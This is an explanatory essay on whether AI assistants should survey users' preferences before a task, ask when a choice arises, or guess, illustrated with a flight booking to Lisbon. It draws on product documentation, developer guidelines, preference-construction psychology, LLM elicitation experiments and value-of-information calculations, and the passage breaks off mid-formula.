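# When an AI assistant should ask about preferences: a survey before the task or a question at the point of decision

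## Ask first, ask at the decision, or guess

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks a person describes in ordinary language. Today's assistants run on large language models. Besides answering questions, they search the web, edit files, write reports and buy tickets, and one request can lead to minutes or hours of work. The request is often only a sentence or two long. To fill in what it leaves out, the assistant can ask the user before it starts, ask when a decision depends on the answer, or guess.

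People leave preferences out of a request for several reasons. Listing every preference for a short trip would take longer than booking it, and most people expect the listener to know the usual ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the term "background desiderata" for standards that a user expects a response to meet but might not mention even when asked about their goals. Its example is a programmer who would not want the code to come back in a different language. Sometimes the user has no preference yet. Few people know what they would pay to avoid a long layover until they see the layover and the price.

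### A fork in a booking

Suppose a woman in Boston tells her assistant to book flights and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon from 12 to 15 May, for less than $2,000 in total. Her request has different kinds of gaps.

The assistant does not know her name as it appears on her passport, or the address of the conference. These are missing facts with one right answer each, and the assistant can find the address on the conference website. It may also not know that she gives a talk at nine on the first morning, so she has to land by the evening of the 11th. That is a hard requirement, like the $2,000 limit, because a flight that lands at noon on the 12th is useless to her at any fare. A preference is what she would choose among acceptable options. A clarifying question can be about any of these, but the assistant has to tell them apart. If it treats "I usually fly direct" as a hard requirement,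 it will reject a cheaper connecting flight she would have taken, and she may miss her talk if it treats her arrival time as a preference.

The assistant searches and finds two flights that meet every requirement. One costs $520 and has an eight-hour layover in Madrid. The other is direct, costs $790, and arrives nine hours sooner. The direct flight costs $270 more, or $30 for each hour it saves. A consultant who has to work the next day would probably pay that readily, but a student paying her own way might prefer the cheaper flight and enjoy an afternoon in Madrid.

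This is a value tradeoff, a choice in which getting more of one thing the user cares about means getting less of another. It is also a fork, a point in a task where different preferences would lead the assistant to take different actions. Not every value tradeoff is a fork. If the direct flight cost only $10 more, the user would still be trading money for time, but nearly everyone would pay the $10, so the assistant could book the seat without asking. The $270 gap is a fork because plausible travellers fall on both sides of the $30 line, and the assistant cannot tell which side this one is on.

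The choice also became specific only after the search found two flights at different prices. Before that, there was only a general suspicion that direct flights might cost more.

### Four policies

An assistant could open with a preference survey, a set of questions it asks before starting work, whether or not the answers turn out to matter. For a trip, it might ask whether the traveler prefers a direct or connecting flight, a window or aisle seat, a morning or evening departure, and a big or small hotel, and whether breakfast is important. If only one hotel near the venue has a room left, the hotel answers don't affect the booking. The flight answer is relevant, but "direct, if possible" does not settle whether she would pay $270 for it.

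Asking at forks, also called lazy or fork-gated asking, means asking about a preference only when the assistant has reached a fork or can foresee one. Here the assistant would search first, reserve the one suitable hotel, and then ask a single question that shows both flights and both fares. The policy also allows early questions. An assistant that knows the Boston to Lisbon route could foresee the choice and ask about it at the start, but without the actual prices.

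Another assistant asks whenever it is unsure what the traveler prefers. It asks whether she wants a window seat, although she can change seats for free until departure, and which of two equally good trains she would like to take from the airport. An assistant that asks only at forks would skip both questions, because she can easily change the seat herself and the choice of train makes no difference that matters to her.

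Finally, the assistant can guess instead of asking. It books one of the flights based on what most travellers choose or on what it knows about this traveller. If it states its assumption before paying, she can object at no cost. Otherwise, she learns about the layover from the confirmation email.

### What products do now

Commercial products already differ on this, and most of them mix the policies. Glean sells an assistant for searching and working with a firm's internal documents. According to *Clarifying questions*, a page of Glean's product documentation, the assistant asks one to three questions before a substantial piece of work, such as a presentation or a multi-step analysis, and only when the request is ambiguous or lacks key details. Each question comes with two to four clickable options and a box for another answer. Users can always press Skip, in which case the assistant uses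 reasonable defaults. It asks no questions when someone only wants to find a document or check a fact. Glean's reason for the difference is that a follow-up message fixes a poor chat answer in seconds, whereas a presentation based on wrong assumptions wastes the minutes it took to generate.

In Glean's example, a user asks for a customer-ready presentation about the company's AI assistant. Glean then uses cards to ask which narrative to build it on, and whether the audience is executives on a first call, a mix of business and technical buyers, or people who want the technical detail. These questions come before the task, as in a survey, but they are closer to questions asked at a point of decision, because a deck for executives would differ from a deck for engineers from the first slide on, and this is clear before the work starts.

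Coding agents, which write and run software over many steps, can ask later, during the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with a tool called AskUserQuestion. *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (Tzolov, 2026) describes a version that Tzolov and his colleagues made for Spring AI, a toolkit for Java programmers. When the model needs input, it writes a multiple-choice question with two to four options, each with a note on its implications and tradeoffs, and passes it to the surrounding program. The program shows the question to the user and returns the answer to the model, which then continues. The model can do this repeatedly during a task.

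An assistant can use such a tool to survey preferences before the task or to ask a question at the point of decision. Tzolov demonstrates a survey, in which a user wants to know which EU country to visit next and the assistant asks about interests, season and budget before suggesting Portugal, Greece and Slovenia. Tzolov reports only one run with one set of answers, so a reader can't tell which answers changed the list.

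An assistant can also show its plan instead of asking a question. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT's GPT-5.4 Thinking model gained the ability in March 2026 to show a plan at the outset, so that a user could redirect it while it was still working. The user doesn't have to answer a question, but does have to notice which choices in the plan matter. The traveller would have to read "search for direct flights" and realise that $270 depended on it.

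### What developers say their models should do

The most detailed published rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it. OpenAI issued new editions in December 2025 and August 2026. It lists no changes to the rules on asking in either, but both also contain small unlisted edits.

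The basic instruction is to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The assistant should first look for the missing information in context, files or the web, and ask the user only if it is still unsure. OpenAI suggests replacing trivial questions with a stated assumption that the user can correct. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, the assistant should make an attempt and say what further information would improve it. Where possible, it should start preliminary work while it waits for a reply.

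OpenAI's worked examples include one request that calls for questions and one that calls for a guess. If someone wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the assistant should ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use. If someone asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to look at another Rochester. OpenAI counts it as a violation to ask which Rochester first. If the guess is wrong, the user only has to type one more line. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, which advises developers who build on that older model, allows a similar choice for ambiguous requests. The model can ask up to three precise questions or give two or three interpretations with clearly labelled assumptions.

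For tasks with consequences outside the chat, OpenAI also wants the assistant and the user to share an understanding of the "scope of autonomy", which covers what the assistant may do, what it may spend, and when it must stop and check. The scope should resolve the most consequential uncertainties about what the user wants without needless exchanges at the start or later. OpenAI worries that too many confirmations will get people into the habit of approving everything.

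In its example, a user asks the assistant to book flights from San Francisco to London and a hotel near Canary Wharf. The assistant replies with a short list of terms, including a budget of $4,000 and the line "I'll assume you prefer non-stop", and invites corrections before it reserves anything. Stating the guess and giving the user a chance to object is much better than guessing silently. But the user has to approve the assumption without knowing what non-stop costs. An assistant that asked at the point of decision would have looked up the fares first and raised the matter only if the difference was worth mentioning. OpenAI's rules also allow this, since the assistant may ask either at once or after it has gathered information and sketched some candidate plans.

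Anthropic gives less of a procedure, in keeping with its general preference for judgement over rules. It says Claude should look for the most plausible reading of what a person wants, neither too literal nor too liberal, should not assume too much about what they "really" want, and should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It is debatable how far this covers the Lisbon flights. The request is clearly worded and both flights satisfy it, but the assistant doesn't know how much the traveller would pay to save an hour. Under a narrow reading of "ambiguity", the assistant would guess the amount rather than ask.

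Advice differs from booking because the person still makes the decision. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (April 2026) offers draft text that developers could put into documents like these. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how a rapid acceleration of AI might go. According to the draft, it will often be important to ask clarifying questions before giving advice, but an assistant with enough context should simply give a recommendation if the user wants one. The note's author tried several scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that they often went straight into detailed analysis when they could have recognised that they knew too little.

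Even so, the model answers in the note usually offer something before the user has replied. A product manager who is restless in his job gets a list of possible directions, then a question about why he is restless. An executive who must divide computing power between teams gets some initial thoughts, then a question about whether the meeting can change. When he says there is no time for a longer process, the assistant tells him what it would do.

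Forethought also warns about annoying people with questions that challenge how they are going about a decision, such as whether they should be making it alone or today. As a compromise, the author would keep such questions for when the stakes are especially high, which would rule them out for a choice of flights to Lisbon. The author calls the conclusions very tentative, after a couple of days' work, and they are one person's considered judgement about what good advice looks like.

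### The case for asking at forks, and the main worry

The argument for asking at the point of decision is that users only get questions whose answers can change what the assistant does, and none that its search has already settled. Their answers are also more informative. Almost anyone would say yes to "Do you prefer direct flights?", but "$520 through Madrid or $790 direct?" shows whether this traveller would pay $270 more to fly direct. Answers given in advance are unreliable largely because the user can't yet see the actual options and prices. Asking later also means the designer doesn't have to predict in January which of thirty possible preferences will matter for a trip in May.

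The main worry is that the assistant will notice the choice too late, or never. Say it begins by ticking "direct flights only" in the search form, because that is what most people want. The $520 fare does not appear, so the assistant has ruled it out without knowing there was a choice to make. Or it pays for a non-refundable room from the 11th and then discovers that the cheapest flight leaves a day earlier. It can still ask, but one of the two answers now means wasting a night's hotel, and the later it asks, the more of its work an answer can undo. The traveller may also be unavailable. She was at her keyboard when she made the request and could have answered a survey then, but two hours later she could be in a meeting, with the fare about to expire.

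## Surveys before the task: reliability and burden

The traveller in Boston was at her keyboard when she asked for the trip, so that would have been a good time for a survey. The survey would have helped only if she could say then what she would want once she saw the fares, and if answering took less effort than it saved her. Psychologists have studied the first condition since the 1960s. Experiments with AI assistants are much newer, and some support asking first.

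### Preferences that people form while answering

The standard economic theory of choice assumes that a person already ranks the options, and that any fair way of asking brings out the same ranking. The second assumption is called procedure invariance. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) reviewed experiments in which it fails and concluded that people often have no settled preference to report and construct one as they answer.

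In one of these experiments, on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, Slovic and Lichtenstein offered players pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and otherwise lost 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, or $2.25. Each player first chose one bet, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The players chose the two bets about equally often, but of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

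So the answer depended on whether people were asked which option they wanted or what each was worth to them. Slovic's explanation is that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough, while people choosing pay more attention to the odds. Asking for a price in money draws attention to the cash prizes. When he and his colleagues replaced those prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The effect also occurs without gambling. When people were offered $1,600 in eighteen months or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, yet 75% put the higher cash value on the later one.

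The economists Grether and Plott drew up thirteen objections to this finding and designed a study to address them all, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in experimental markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, got feedback, and were harshly penalized for inconsistency. A preference survey has none of these features, since the user answers once and sees what the answer led to only when the booking arrives.

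The Lisbon trip has the same two kinds of question. A survey might ask the traveller to name a price, such as how much extra she would pay to fly direct. At the point of decision, the assistant asks her to choose between the $520 flight through Madrid and the $790 direct one. She could sincerely answer "$150" to the first question and still choose the direct flight, which costs $270 more. Slovic says the experiments show only a discrepancy, so we can't conclude that the choice is her true preference and the price a mistake. But the assistant has a practical reason to go by the choice, because it has to choose a flight for her.

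Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) reached a similar conclusion about shopping in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*. They argue that because people have limited capacity to process information, they often lack well-defined preferences and build them with whatever strategy suits the task. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology because, in their view, a survey partly builds the preferences it records. They propose a "building code" to help survey designers avoid known faults.

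This is a problem for late questions too. If people build preferences from what is in front of them, their answer at the point of decision depends on what the assistant chose to show them. In a well-known effect called asymmetric dominance, adding an option that is plainly worse than one of the others draws people towards the better of the two. If the assistant listed a third flight, also direct but slower and at $840, the $790 flight would look like a bargain. Seeing real options makes the answer more relevant to the decision, but the way the assistant presents them can still affect it.

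### Experience makes preferences steadier

People can state some preferences in advance. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and develop more stable ones with experience. Their example is a man buying his first pushchair, who sees that some are heavy and some are light but can't tell whether to choose a heavy one for stability or a light one for easy steering. A mother who has already owned a heavy one knows that she wants a light one and that weight matters more to her than any other listed feature.

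To study how this happens, they needed something unfamiliar to everyone, and chose unpleasant noises. They recruited 84 students, who earned points towards their pay for listening to sounds that varied in loudness and length. Louder sounds generally earned more points. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, and a second group also heard them. The other two groups chose which of two sounds to hear. One of these groups had trivial choices, because one sound in each pair earned fewer points for the same noise, while the other faced real tradeoffs. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new sounds.

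Preferences stabilised fastest in the group that had faced tradeoffs. In two further studies, Hoeffler and Ariely found that making a choice, and making choices repeatedly, also made preferences steadier.

An annoying noise is very different from a hotel, but the result still gives a designer some guidance. A consultant who flies twice a month has often chosen between saving money and saving time, so if she says she will pay up to about $40 for each hour a direct flight saves, the assistant can probably rely on her answer. Someone booking their first long-haul trip will answer just as readily, but with much less experience to draw on. Both answers look the same on the survey form, so asking how often the user has made this kind of decision might be more useful than asking another question about what they prefer.

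### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how well people can describe their preferences to an AI that will act for them. In their opening example, which is close to the Lisbon booking, a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and the AI buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover that the traveller never thought to rule out. Their experiment used lotteries, where each option is a list of prizes and probabilities.

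Participants first chose between lotteries in 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, for example because one lottery was better in every respect. Five were hard, with similar average payouts and no obvious shortcut. The other six, which Ellis and Huang call behavioural questions, tested for well-known inconsistencies in how people handle risk. Someone might first choose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one, and later between a 25% chance of the first prize and a 20% chance of the second. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, a person should pick the same prize both times, but many people pick the certain prize at first and the larger prize later.

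The participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose lotteries for them. They spent at least a minute on it, with their 13 choices still on the screen, and they knew that the AI's decisions could determine their bonus. After that, they made 13 new choices of the same kinds, without knowing that the experimenters would use these to score the AI. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang dropped six who wrote nothing about their preferences in the prompt and 23 who pasted text in, leaving 267.

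Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices, with different information each time.

| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The prompt the person wrote | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point advantage of choices over written prompts is statistically reliable, and it appeared for easy, hard and behavioural questions. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, so Claude seems to have used the choices about as well as such a model can. Just two choices were enough to match the written prompt on average if they came from the hard or behavioural questions. Two easy ones were not, presumably because almost everyone answers those the same way.

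People could have written better prompts. When Claude wrote a prompt based on a participant's 13 choices, the prompt worked about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's prompts were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239 for the human ones. People often used words like "highest" and "chance", while Claude wrote about expected value. The improvement depends on which model writes the prompt. GPT-5.4's prompts did no better than the human ones, although GPT-5.4 predicted well from Claude's prompts.

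Results differed widely between people. The AI with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the AI with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the clearest advantage among people who showed more of the inconsistencies that the behavioural questions test for. Each additional inconsistency lowered the accuracy of predictions from the prompt by about 4.1 points and from the choices by about 2.6. Among people who showed none, the gap was not significant. Ellis and Huang suggest that less consistent people have more complex preferences, which are harder to put into words but still show up in their choices.

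Participants could not tell which method suited them. When they were asked to pick one of the two AIs to decide for them, 56% picked the more accurate one, excluding ties, which is not reliably better than chance. Letting users choose between describing their preferences and answering example questions would therefore not help much.

This experiment compares choosing with describing. Ellis and Huang collected both the choices and the prompt before the AI did anything, so both are surveys in the terms used here, one made of concrete examples and the other a blank box. Nobody answered a question at the point of decision, so the experiment is not direct evidence for asking late. It does suggest that a survey should have people choose between examples instead of asking them for general statements. A question at the point of decision also offers a choice between concrete options, so it may share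 the advantage, but the experiment did not test that.

The gap of three percentage points is also small, less than half a question per person out of 13. The AI managed 65% with no information. The prompt added six points to that and the choices nine, so describing one's preferences was still useful. But the experiment favored written prompts, because participants had just made 13 relevant choices and could look at them as they wrote. Someone who opens a travel assistant has had no such practice. Trips also vary in many more ways than lotteries do, so two example choices could easily miss the feature that matters.

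Predictions based on the written prompt conflicted with those based on the choices in about a quarter of cases. When the models had both sources, Claude's prediction followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4's did in 49%. An assistant that gives more weight to written instructions, including survey answers, might keep booking direct flights because of a line in the user's profile, even after she has taken the cheaper connection several times.

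### Five minutes of questions

The strongest evidence for asking first comes from Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They had a language model survey people's preferences before a task, choosing each question based on the previous answers, and called the method generative active task elicitation (GATE).

They describe the aim as making a weighted sum as small as possible:

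α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is everything the user has said, and C(s) is the effort it took to say it, measured for example in words typed. The user's real judgements are f, the model's predictions from s are f̂(s), and A measures how far apart they are. The weights α and β set how much effort counts relative to error. An assistant that guesses without asking has zero C but a large A, while a very long survey makes A small but C large.

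Li and colleagues limited each person's effort to five minutes and compared the errors. They divided 388 people among three topics. Some told the model what online articles they like to read, some when it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and some what they think a valid email address looks like. GPT-4 interviewed most of them using one of three methods. It made up examples for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions. For each topic, another group wrote a description of their preferences without help. For the articles, two more groups rated existing articles from a large collection.

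Everyone then judged 16 articles, 28 bread thefts or 54 email addresses as test cases. GPT-4 estimated how likely the person was to answer yes to each. Li and colleagues scored each method by how much the interview raised the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answers, and gave more credit to methods that improved sooner.

Open-ended questions worked better than the written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the bread. In the 2023 preprint, Li and colleagues report that the interviews improved on written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons when the measure took speed into account, and in six of ten when it counted only final accuracy. Much of the advantage, then, came from reaching accurate results sooner. The gains came quickly and levelled off within the five minutes, after which more questions might not have been worth the effort.

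Li and colleagues also asked people to rate how mentally demanding the exercise was, from 1 to 7. On average, people found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description of their preferences, and judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions were the easiest.

People also overestimated how well they had described their preferences. Those who described their taste in articles first rated their coverage of it at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For the bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, and then accepted one that ended in .edu. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information, although that may be chance. People had left out cases that did not occur to them until they saw one, as one would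 expect if people form some of their preferences on the spot.

Li and colleagues compared the share of yes answers on each test case and found no shift between people who had been interviewed and people who had written alone. This goes against the stronger versions of the constructed-preference view, under which the interview questions should have changed people's judgments. A comparison of group averages could miss individual changes that cancel out, but the result gives some reassurance that a few minutes of neutral questions do not push everyone in one direction.

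This gives limited support for a survey before a task. Only the articles involve preferences in the sense used here. What makes an email address valid is closer to a matter of knowledge, and when theft is acceptable is a moral judgement. Li and colleagues compared the interview with a description written without help, and had no group whom the assistant asked only when it reached a case it could not decide. The test cases also came straight after the interview and covered only its subject, whereas someone writing a travel survey has to guess which subjects will come up. The experiment does show that an assistant that asks first should ask questions rather than request a description, and should let later questions depend on earlier answers.

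Such an interview needs some control, because the model can get stuck on one topic. In a trial with another model, Mixtral, a participant mentioned a love of post-apocalyptic fiction. Mixtral's questions moved from non-fiction on societal collapse to disaster response, then to emergency shelters and water purification, and were still on the subject more than ten turns later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the next question was whether they had read any articles about how running builds resilience in emergencies.

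Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, addressed this by taking the choice of question away from the language model. In their system, the language model first lists ten features that might matter to a reader of news, such as whether an article is about science. A statistical model keeps an estimate θ of how much weight this reader gives to each feature. If φ(a) lists the features of article a, the estimated probability that the reader prefers a to b is

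σ(θ · φ(a) − θ · φ(b))

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two articles with equal scores give 50%. The system considers all the pairs of imaginary articles that it could ask about and picks the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about θ the most. The language model then turns that pair into a readable question. After each answer the system updates its estimate. With about 40 people per version and five minutes of questions, it learned to predict choices between New York Times articles better than the earlier methods in which a language model made up its own questions.

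This is an efficient way to learn about a reader in general. But the system counts any reduction in uncertainty about θ as useful, even when no recommendation depends on it. If applied to travel, it could ask about window or aisle seats just because travellers are evenly split.

### When the user has no preference to report

Both kinds of question work only if the user can answer them. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that users often can't, and that most tests of assistants don't show this, because the simulated user has a complete list of preferences and answers every question correctly. An assistant does best in these tests by asking many questions at the start, in the kind of survey that people would find tiresome.

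Their user model, CoPref, uses a distinction from the economics of information. People already know what they want from search features, such as price or size, and only need to be asked. For experience features, such as a neckline, they need to see examples before they can say what they like. For credence features, they need an explanation first. Few people have a preference between viscose and lyocell until they learn the difference. In CoPref, a question is enough only for search features. The user stays silent about an experience feature until the assistant shows examples, and about a credence feature until the assistant explains it.

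To check this with real people, Saracay and colleagues had 25 participants imagine buying a sweater and asked them a question about each of ten features. Participants could answer, ask for examples, or ask for an explanation. All of them asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that all 25 treated the same way, so a designer cannot sort the questions once and for all into those that people can answer and those they can't.

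This study was small, and its measure was lenient. Participants who typed anything after seeing the examples counted as having formed a preference, and nobody checked whether the preference lasted or whether they liked the sweater. The study also had no group that just got the same question twice. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a survey in which everyone is expected to give ten answers.

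CoShop is a benchmark, or standardised test, built on this model. An assistant talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences formed during the conversation. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. Each of the three catalogues had 100 simulated shoppers.

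Saracay and colleagues tested five models, and the highest score on any catalogue was 56%, by GPT-5.2 on clothes. GPT-5.2 scored only 21% on films and 6% on books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it had the full list of preferences at the start and 27.6% when it had to learn them by talking to the shopper, so it could search well enough once it knew what to look for. The most telling result is that GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer a question about any feature, but 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples or explanations for some features.

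The assistants asked many questions and showed examples, but rarely explained anything. When they showed an item, they tended to describe it in terms of what the shopper had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced those descriptions with full lists of the item's features, GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%. Shoppers are unlikely to want to read every feature of every item, but the result suggests that good descriptions of real options can partly substitute for questions.

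The scores deserve some scepticism, and not only because newer models may do better. The simulated shoppers follow CoPref's rules, so a question about an experience feature fails however well the assistant words it. Saracay and colleagues sorted the features by comparing each customer's past purchases with the catalogue, and treated whatever was rare in the catalogue as needing an explanation. Any one author is rare among 39,050 books, so the author's name needed explaining for every reader, and a simulated reader can't say whose books they like until the assistant has explained that feature. Scoring is also strict, because a shopper who leaves with a different sweater they would have liked just as much counts as a failure.

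With those reservations, CoShop is evidence against asking about preferences at any time. If the traveller has no idea what an eight-hour layover in Madrid is like, she can't say on Monday morning what she would pay to avoid it, and she still won't know when she has to choose a flight. The late question does have the advantage of showing her two real flights. For an experience feature, that may be all she needs. For the difference between two fare classes, the assistant would have to explain the refund rules first, whenever it asked. A survey could include examples and explanations too, but that would make it longer, and most of them would be about things that never come up.

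### What the questions cost the user

The experiments provide less evidence about burden than about accuracy. Li and colleagues found that people rated answering questions as less mentally demanding than writing a description. But the study didn't test whether people would rather answer questions for five minutes than have the assistant start the task immediately.

All these participants had also signed up for a study. Li and colleagues paid an average of $12 an hour, and the people in Ellis and Huang's study earned about $12 for 27 minutes. Even so, to reduce fatigue, Ellis and Huang added a short break after every six lottery questions, during which participants looked for camouflaged animals in pictures. A traveller looking for a flight isn't paid to answer questions, and she can skip them, click through without reading, or close the window. In CoShop, Saracay and colleagues limited the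 assistants to 20 questions per conversation, based on earlier estimates of how many people will tolerate before they drop out. Since 20 is an upper limit, a sensible survey would ask far fewer.

Even capable models waste questions when they ask before searching. GPT-5.2 asked each CoShop shopper a median of nine questions and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the shopper had already said clearly. One shopper wanted a popular ensemble film from the 1970s or 80s with a strong female lead and not too much action. GPT-5.2 asked at least ten questions without searching for one. It asked whether "mystery" was a hard requirement or a strong preference, whether "survival" meant a disaster or could be about someone's career, and how strict the shopper was about the female lead.

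The difference between a requirement and a preference matters, as the Lisbon example showed, but these questions are useful only if no film fits the whole description, and they take the user just as long to answer when one does. A quick search would have shown whether one did. If it had found three suitable films, the shopper would never have had to decide how strictly they meant "mystery".

The user bears this burden on every task unless the assistant remembers the survey answers. If a survey takes five minutes and its answers serve for fifty trips, it averages six seconds a trip, less than it takes to read a single question about two flights. For a one-off task, the user spends the full five minutes on one booking.

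### What belongs in a short survey

A short survey works best for things the user certainly knows and that nearly every version of the task depends on. The first of these is the goal. An assistant booking a trip would plan differently for a conference than for a holiday, and the traveller can say which it is without seeing any flights.

The assistant also needs to know about hard requirements before it searches, because they determine which flights are acceptable. The traveller knows when her talk is, and no fare will change that, but she may not think to mention it. Asking "Is there a time you absolutely have to be there by?" can prevent an expensive mistake. An open question is better here than a list of likely constraints, which would be long and would probably leave out hers.

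Some facts are stable and come up repeatedly, such as the name on her passport, her home airport, or a food allergy. They don't depend on what is on offer, and she doesn't have to construct an answer, so the assistant shouldn't ask for them again at every booking. They do go out of date when people move house or renew a passport, so it should show her what it has on file and let her change it.

Survey questions about preferences are harder to justify. The best preferences to ask about are those that the user has acted on many times and that affect many tasks. There may be few of these, since only a few dimensions tend to matter to any one user. If a survey does ask about a tradeoff, it should use an example on which people differ. The answer to "Would you pay $270 to arrive nine hours sooner?" is informative, as the answers to the hard lotteries were.

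Even a good answer to that question is about one imaginary flight. Next month she might be able to save four hours for $180 on a trip her employer is paying for, and the assistant will have to decide whether her earlier answer is enough to choose a flight for her.

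## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

Suppose the assistant has found the two flights to Lisbon and has only a rough idea of what the traveller would pay to arrive nine hours sooner. Before it asks her, it can check four things in order:

1. Would different answers lead it to take different actions?
2. Is the user the only source of the answer?
3. Is the expected loss from guessing greater than the question cost?
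4. Could she undo a wrong choice cheaply?

The first two checks need no arithmetic and rule out many questions. The assistant shouldn't ask which hotel she prefers if only one has a room, or when her talk starts if her calendar shows the time. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to questions from customer-service assistants. It counts a question as valuable only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. A question about a shopper's preferred size meets all four criteria, but one about a price shown on the product page fails the second.

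The third check compares two costs, so it needs numbers.

### When guessing costs more than asking

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Decision theorists, including Ronald Howard in *Information Value Theory* (1966), worked out the idea in the 1960s. You calculate the value by subtracting how well you expect to do if you choose now from how well you expect to do if you hear the answer first.

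The figures in this flight example are invented. Suppose saving nine hours is worth either $310 or $230 to the traveller. The direct flight costs $270 more, so she would be $40 better off flying direct in the first case and $40 better off going through Madrid in the second. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the value is $310. Her expected loss is then 0.3 × $40, or $12, if it books the direct flight, and 0.7 × $40, or $28, if it books the other one. The direct flight is therefore its best guess. An accurate answer would remove the $12 of expected loss, so it is worth $12.

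Let e be the chance that the best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the question cost. If the answer is fully accurate, the assistant should ask when

e × L > c

Suppose reading and answering the question costs her the equivalent of $5 in time and interruption. At e = 0.3, the expected loss from guessing is $12, so the assistant should ask. If she had flown direct on nine of her last ten similar trips, e might be 0.1. The expected loss would then be $4, and the assistant should book the flight without asking. The break-even value of e is 5/40, or 0.125.

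Users sometimes answer inaccurately, even when they can see the options. If e′ is the chance that the assistant still chooses wrongly after hearing the answer, the question is worth (e − e′) × L. If e′ is 10%, asking reduces a 30% chance of error to 10%, which is worth $8. That still exceeds $5, but the break-even chance of error rises from 12.5% to 22.5%.

The first check in the list follows from the same calculation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an assistant updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best available action, an answer can't make its choice worse on average, leaving aside the burden of asking. The assistant can always do what it would have done without the answer. If it would do that whatever the user said, the answer has no value, because all the value comes from answers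 that would make it switch to another action.

The same reasoning can include a third option, doing nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes its use in LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that helped people make appointments from their email. When someone opened a message in Outlook, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability p that they wanted to use the calendar. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether to do so, or do nothing.

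Each option has one value if the person wants the help and another if they don't. Its expected value is the average of the two, weighted by p, the probability that they want it. On an invented scale, acting is worth 1 if the person wants the help and 0 if they don't, doing nothing is the reverse, and asking is worth 0.8 either way because it is a small nuisance. The expected values are then p for acting, 1 − p for doing nothing, and 0.8 for asking. With these values, LookOut should do nothing when p is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%.

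Horvitz points out that these thresholds should change with the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the threshold for opening one should be higher. On a large screen the window gets in the way less, so the threshold can be lower. Users could also set the values or the thresholds themselves. Horvitz describes LookOut's design but doesn't test whether these thresholds served people better than a simpler rule.

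The traveller needs a flight, so doing nothing isn't an option, and the only threshold is between asking and acting. With the figures above, and assuming her answer would be accurate, the assistant should book without asking if it is more than 87.5% sure.

### If she can undo the choice

So far, L has been the loss if the mistake isn't corrected. Suppose instead that she can cancel for free within a day, and that telling the assistant to switch flights costs her $5, the same as answering a question. Guessing is then cheaper than asking, because she has to write back only when the guess is wrong, but would have to answer a question every time. At e = 0.3, guessing costs her $1.50 on average.

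This works only if she notices the mistake. If she spots a wrong booking with probability n, her expected loss from a guess is

e × (5n + 40(1 − n))

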